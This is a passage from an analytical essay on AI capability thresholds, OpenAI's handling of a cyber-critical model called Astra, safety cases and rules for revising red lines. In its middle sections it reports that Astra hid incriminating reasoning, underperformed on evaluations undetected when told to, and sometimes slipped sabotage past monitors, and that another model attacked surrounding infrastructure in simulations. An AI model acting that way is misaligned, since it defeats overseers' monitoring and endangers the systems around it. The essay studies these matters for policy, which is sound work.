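OpenAI's rule was stricter as written. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI then had to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not define that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI would therefore set its own conditions for resuming development.

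On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run, which resumed on 28 August.

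OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring had not covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Any rule that assigns safeguards by measured capability has this weakness, because if testers underestimate a model, its safeguards will be too weak.

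OpenAI published the evidence for the final designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

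These are a few systems, while the definition requires "many". OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, and chose not to.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. It judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

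OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. Monitoring, one of the main safeguards, had therefore become less reliable as the model became more dangerous. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

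OpenAI was still revising the framework when Astra came out. Most of it dated from 2023, according to Axios, and OpenAI had begun the rewrite only as models approached its highest thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but the first model reached that level before the update was done.

### Safety cases in place of thresholds

OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries already used them, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It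 called full safety cases a "north star", because AI is harder than an aircraft to analyse rigorously. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A safety case for Astra might start from the claim that releasing it will not lead to severe cyber harm. To support that, it would have to show at least that criminals cannot get dangerous help from the model and that the model will not attack anything on its own. The second claim might rest partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning. A reviewer could then object that Astra can sometimes evade those monitors and ask what else supports the second claim, which they could not do with a capability score.

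People may write the safety argument to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. A developer that has already sold its next model to customers could easily make a similar assumption.

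Safety cases do not remove the need for thresholds, because somebody still has to decide which systems need a safety case. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for example, applies when models at least as capable as Sol are trained or evaluated with tools. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also wants developers to agree on successive limits and show adequate safeguards at each before going further. Under that proposal, reaching a capability limit would trigger the safety case, which would determine whether the developer may proceed.

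### Learning or commercial pressure

One reading of both records is that evaluators found they could not say exactly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that crossing it revealed too little about the danger, so they began to judge the risk directly. The other reading is that the companies kept their thresholds until these began to restrict what they could do, and then moved them.

The timing seems to favour the second reading, but only weakly. Anthropic narrowed its security standard a week before it applied, and dropped its AI research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out that a model had crossed it. OpenAI announced its rewrite eleven days after Astra's first warning. But people would also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, since that is when the tests become hard to interpret.

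Anthropic kept its protections against biological weapons, which were expensive but allowed it to go on selling the model. It gave up the pause and the unilateral commitment to the highest security, which might have prevented it from doing so. Ambiguous thresholds alone would not explain this difference, because the company could not say whether its models had crossed the biological threshold either. In its own explanation, Anthropic also largely concedes that commercial pressure played a part, since the fear of falling behind is a form of that pressure, even if the motive for staying ahead is safety.

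OpenAI's record is more mixed. The company declared a threshold crossed on debatable evidence, delayed its most important product and accepted expensive monitoring. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have done less. But OpenAI itself made the judgement that allowed Astra's release, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that it promoted the model the same day as better than Anthropic's best. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, which the company disputes. OpenAI also still asks Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a conclusion that capability is a poor guide to harm.

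The best evidence would be a decision that lost a company money. If its own risk assessment led it to withhold a finished model while competitors sold similar ones, that would strongly support the first reading. If companies repeatedly acknowledged rising danger in their risk reports but released the model every time, that would support the second. It would also help to know whether the companies' internal risk estimates changed before or after their policies did. An auditor with access to the records could establish this.

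A third test is which laws the companies support. If competition was the only obstacle to a pause, Anthropic should want a law that imposes one on every company. The draft bill it circulated in October 2026 let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent, which counts somewhat against that explanation, although Anthropic then agreed to revise the bill. Williams and Freund had already argued in March that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, but they still preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep.

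On the present evidence, commercial pressure explains which capability thresholds developers weakened or dropped better than the difficulty of measurement does, though that difficulty better explains why nobody could say when models had crossed them. A law that binds every developer would reduce the commercial pressure but would not make capabilities easier to measure.

### Rules for moving a line

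Developers should not revise a trigger that their own models are close to crossing. A legislature could set the prohibition's purpose, the severity of harm it covers and the penalties, and let a regulator adjust the capabilities and test scores that trigger it, with advice from a panel outside the industry. Developers should be able to propose changes and submit evidence, since they often know the most.

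Anyone who proposes to loosen a trigger should have to state what has changed and provide evidence. Evidence that defences have improved might be how quickly hospitals now install patches, and evidence that the capability has spread might be an open model's result on the same test. A competitor's reckless release is a poor reason by itself, because it may make the world more dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework sensibly lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival.

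Regulators also have to watch for changes to the tests, because these can shift a threshold in practice even if its wording stays the same. When OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology, it reported Astra's results on the old tests one last time alongside its results on the new ones. A law should require this overlap so that outsiders can see whether a model passes only because the test has changed.

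The notice required for a change should depend on whether it loosens or tightens the trigger. A loosening could require six months' public notice and exclude any model that a developer is already testing when the change is proposed. Such a rule would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard a week before relying on the narrower version. A tightening sometimes has to take effect immediately, but officials should then have to confirm it with fuller evidence within, say, 90 days or let it lapse.

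Ordinary procedures are too slow for revising the trigger. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add such agents to its most restricted list. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The treaty's general purpose criterion covered the poison in the meantime, but a list of AI capabilities might have no equivalent, and 27 months is several times as long as an open model might need to catch up.

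It is harder to settle whether loosening the trigger should require stronger evidence than tightening it. Suppose a ban is worthwhile when the chance that a covered system is harmful exceeds 1%, and the best estimate runs from 0.5% to 3%. If whoever wants a change has to prove the case for it, the trigger stays where it is, even if it was set there by accident. If the burden of proof always falls on those who want fewer restrictions, the ban applies. That is the better default where a mistake is irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

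The drawback of this default is that red lines accumulate. Officials already have reason to leave a restriction alone, because people blame them for a catastrophe they allowed but rarely for a medicine that was never invented because of a restriction. The Wassenaar members took four years to fix a definition that almost everyone in the security industry thought was wrong. To counter this, each red line could expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it on fresh evidence. Where a mistake would be irreversible, an expired red line could become a capability threshold, so that developers would still have to show adequate safeguards before proceeding.
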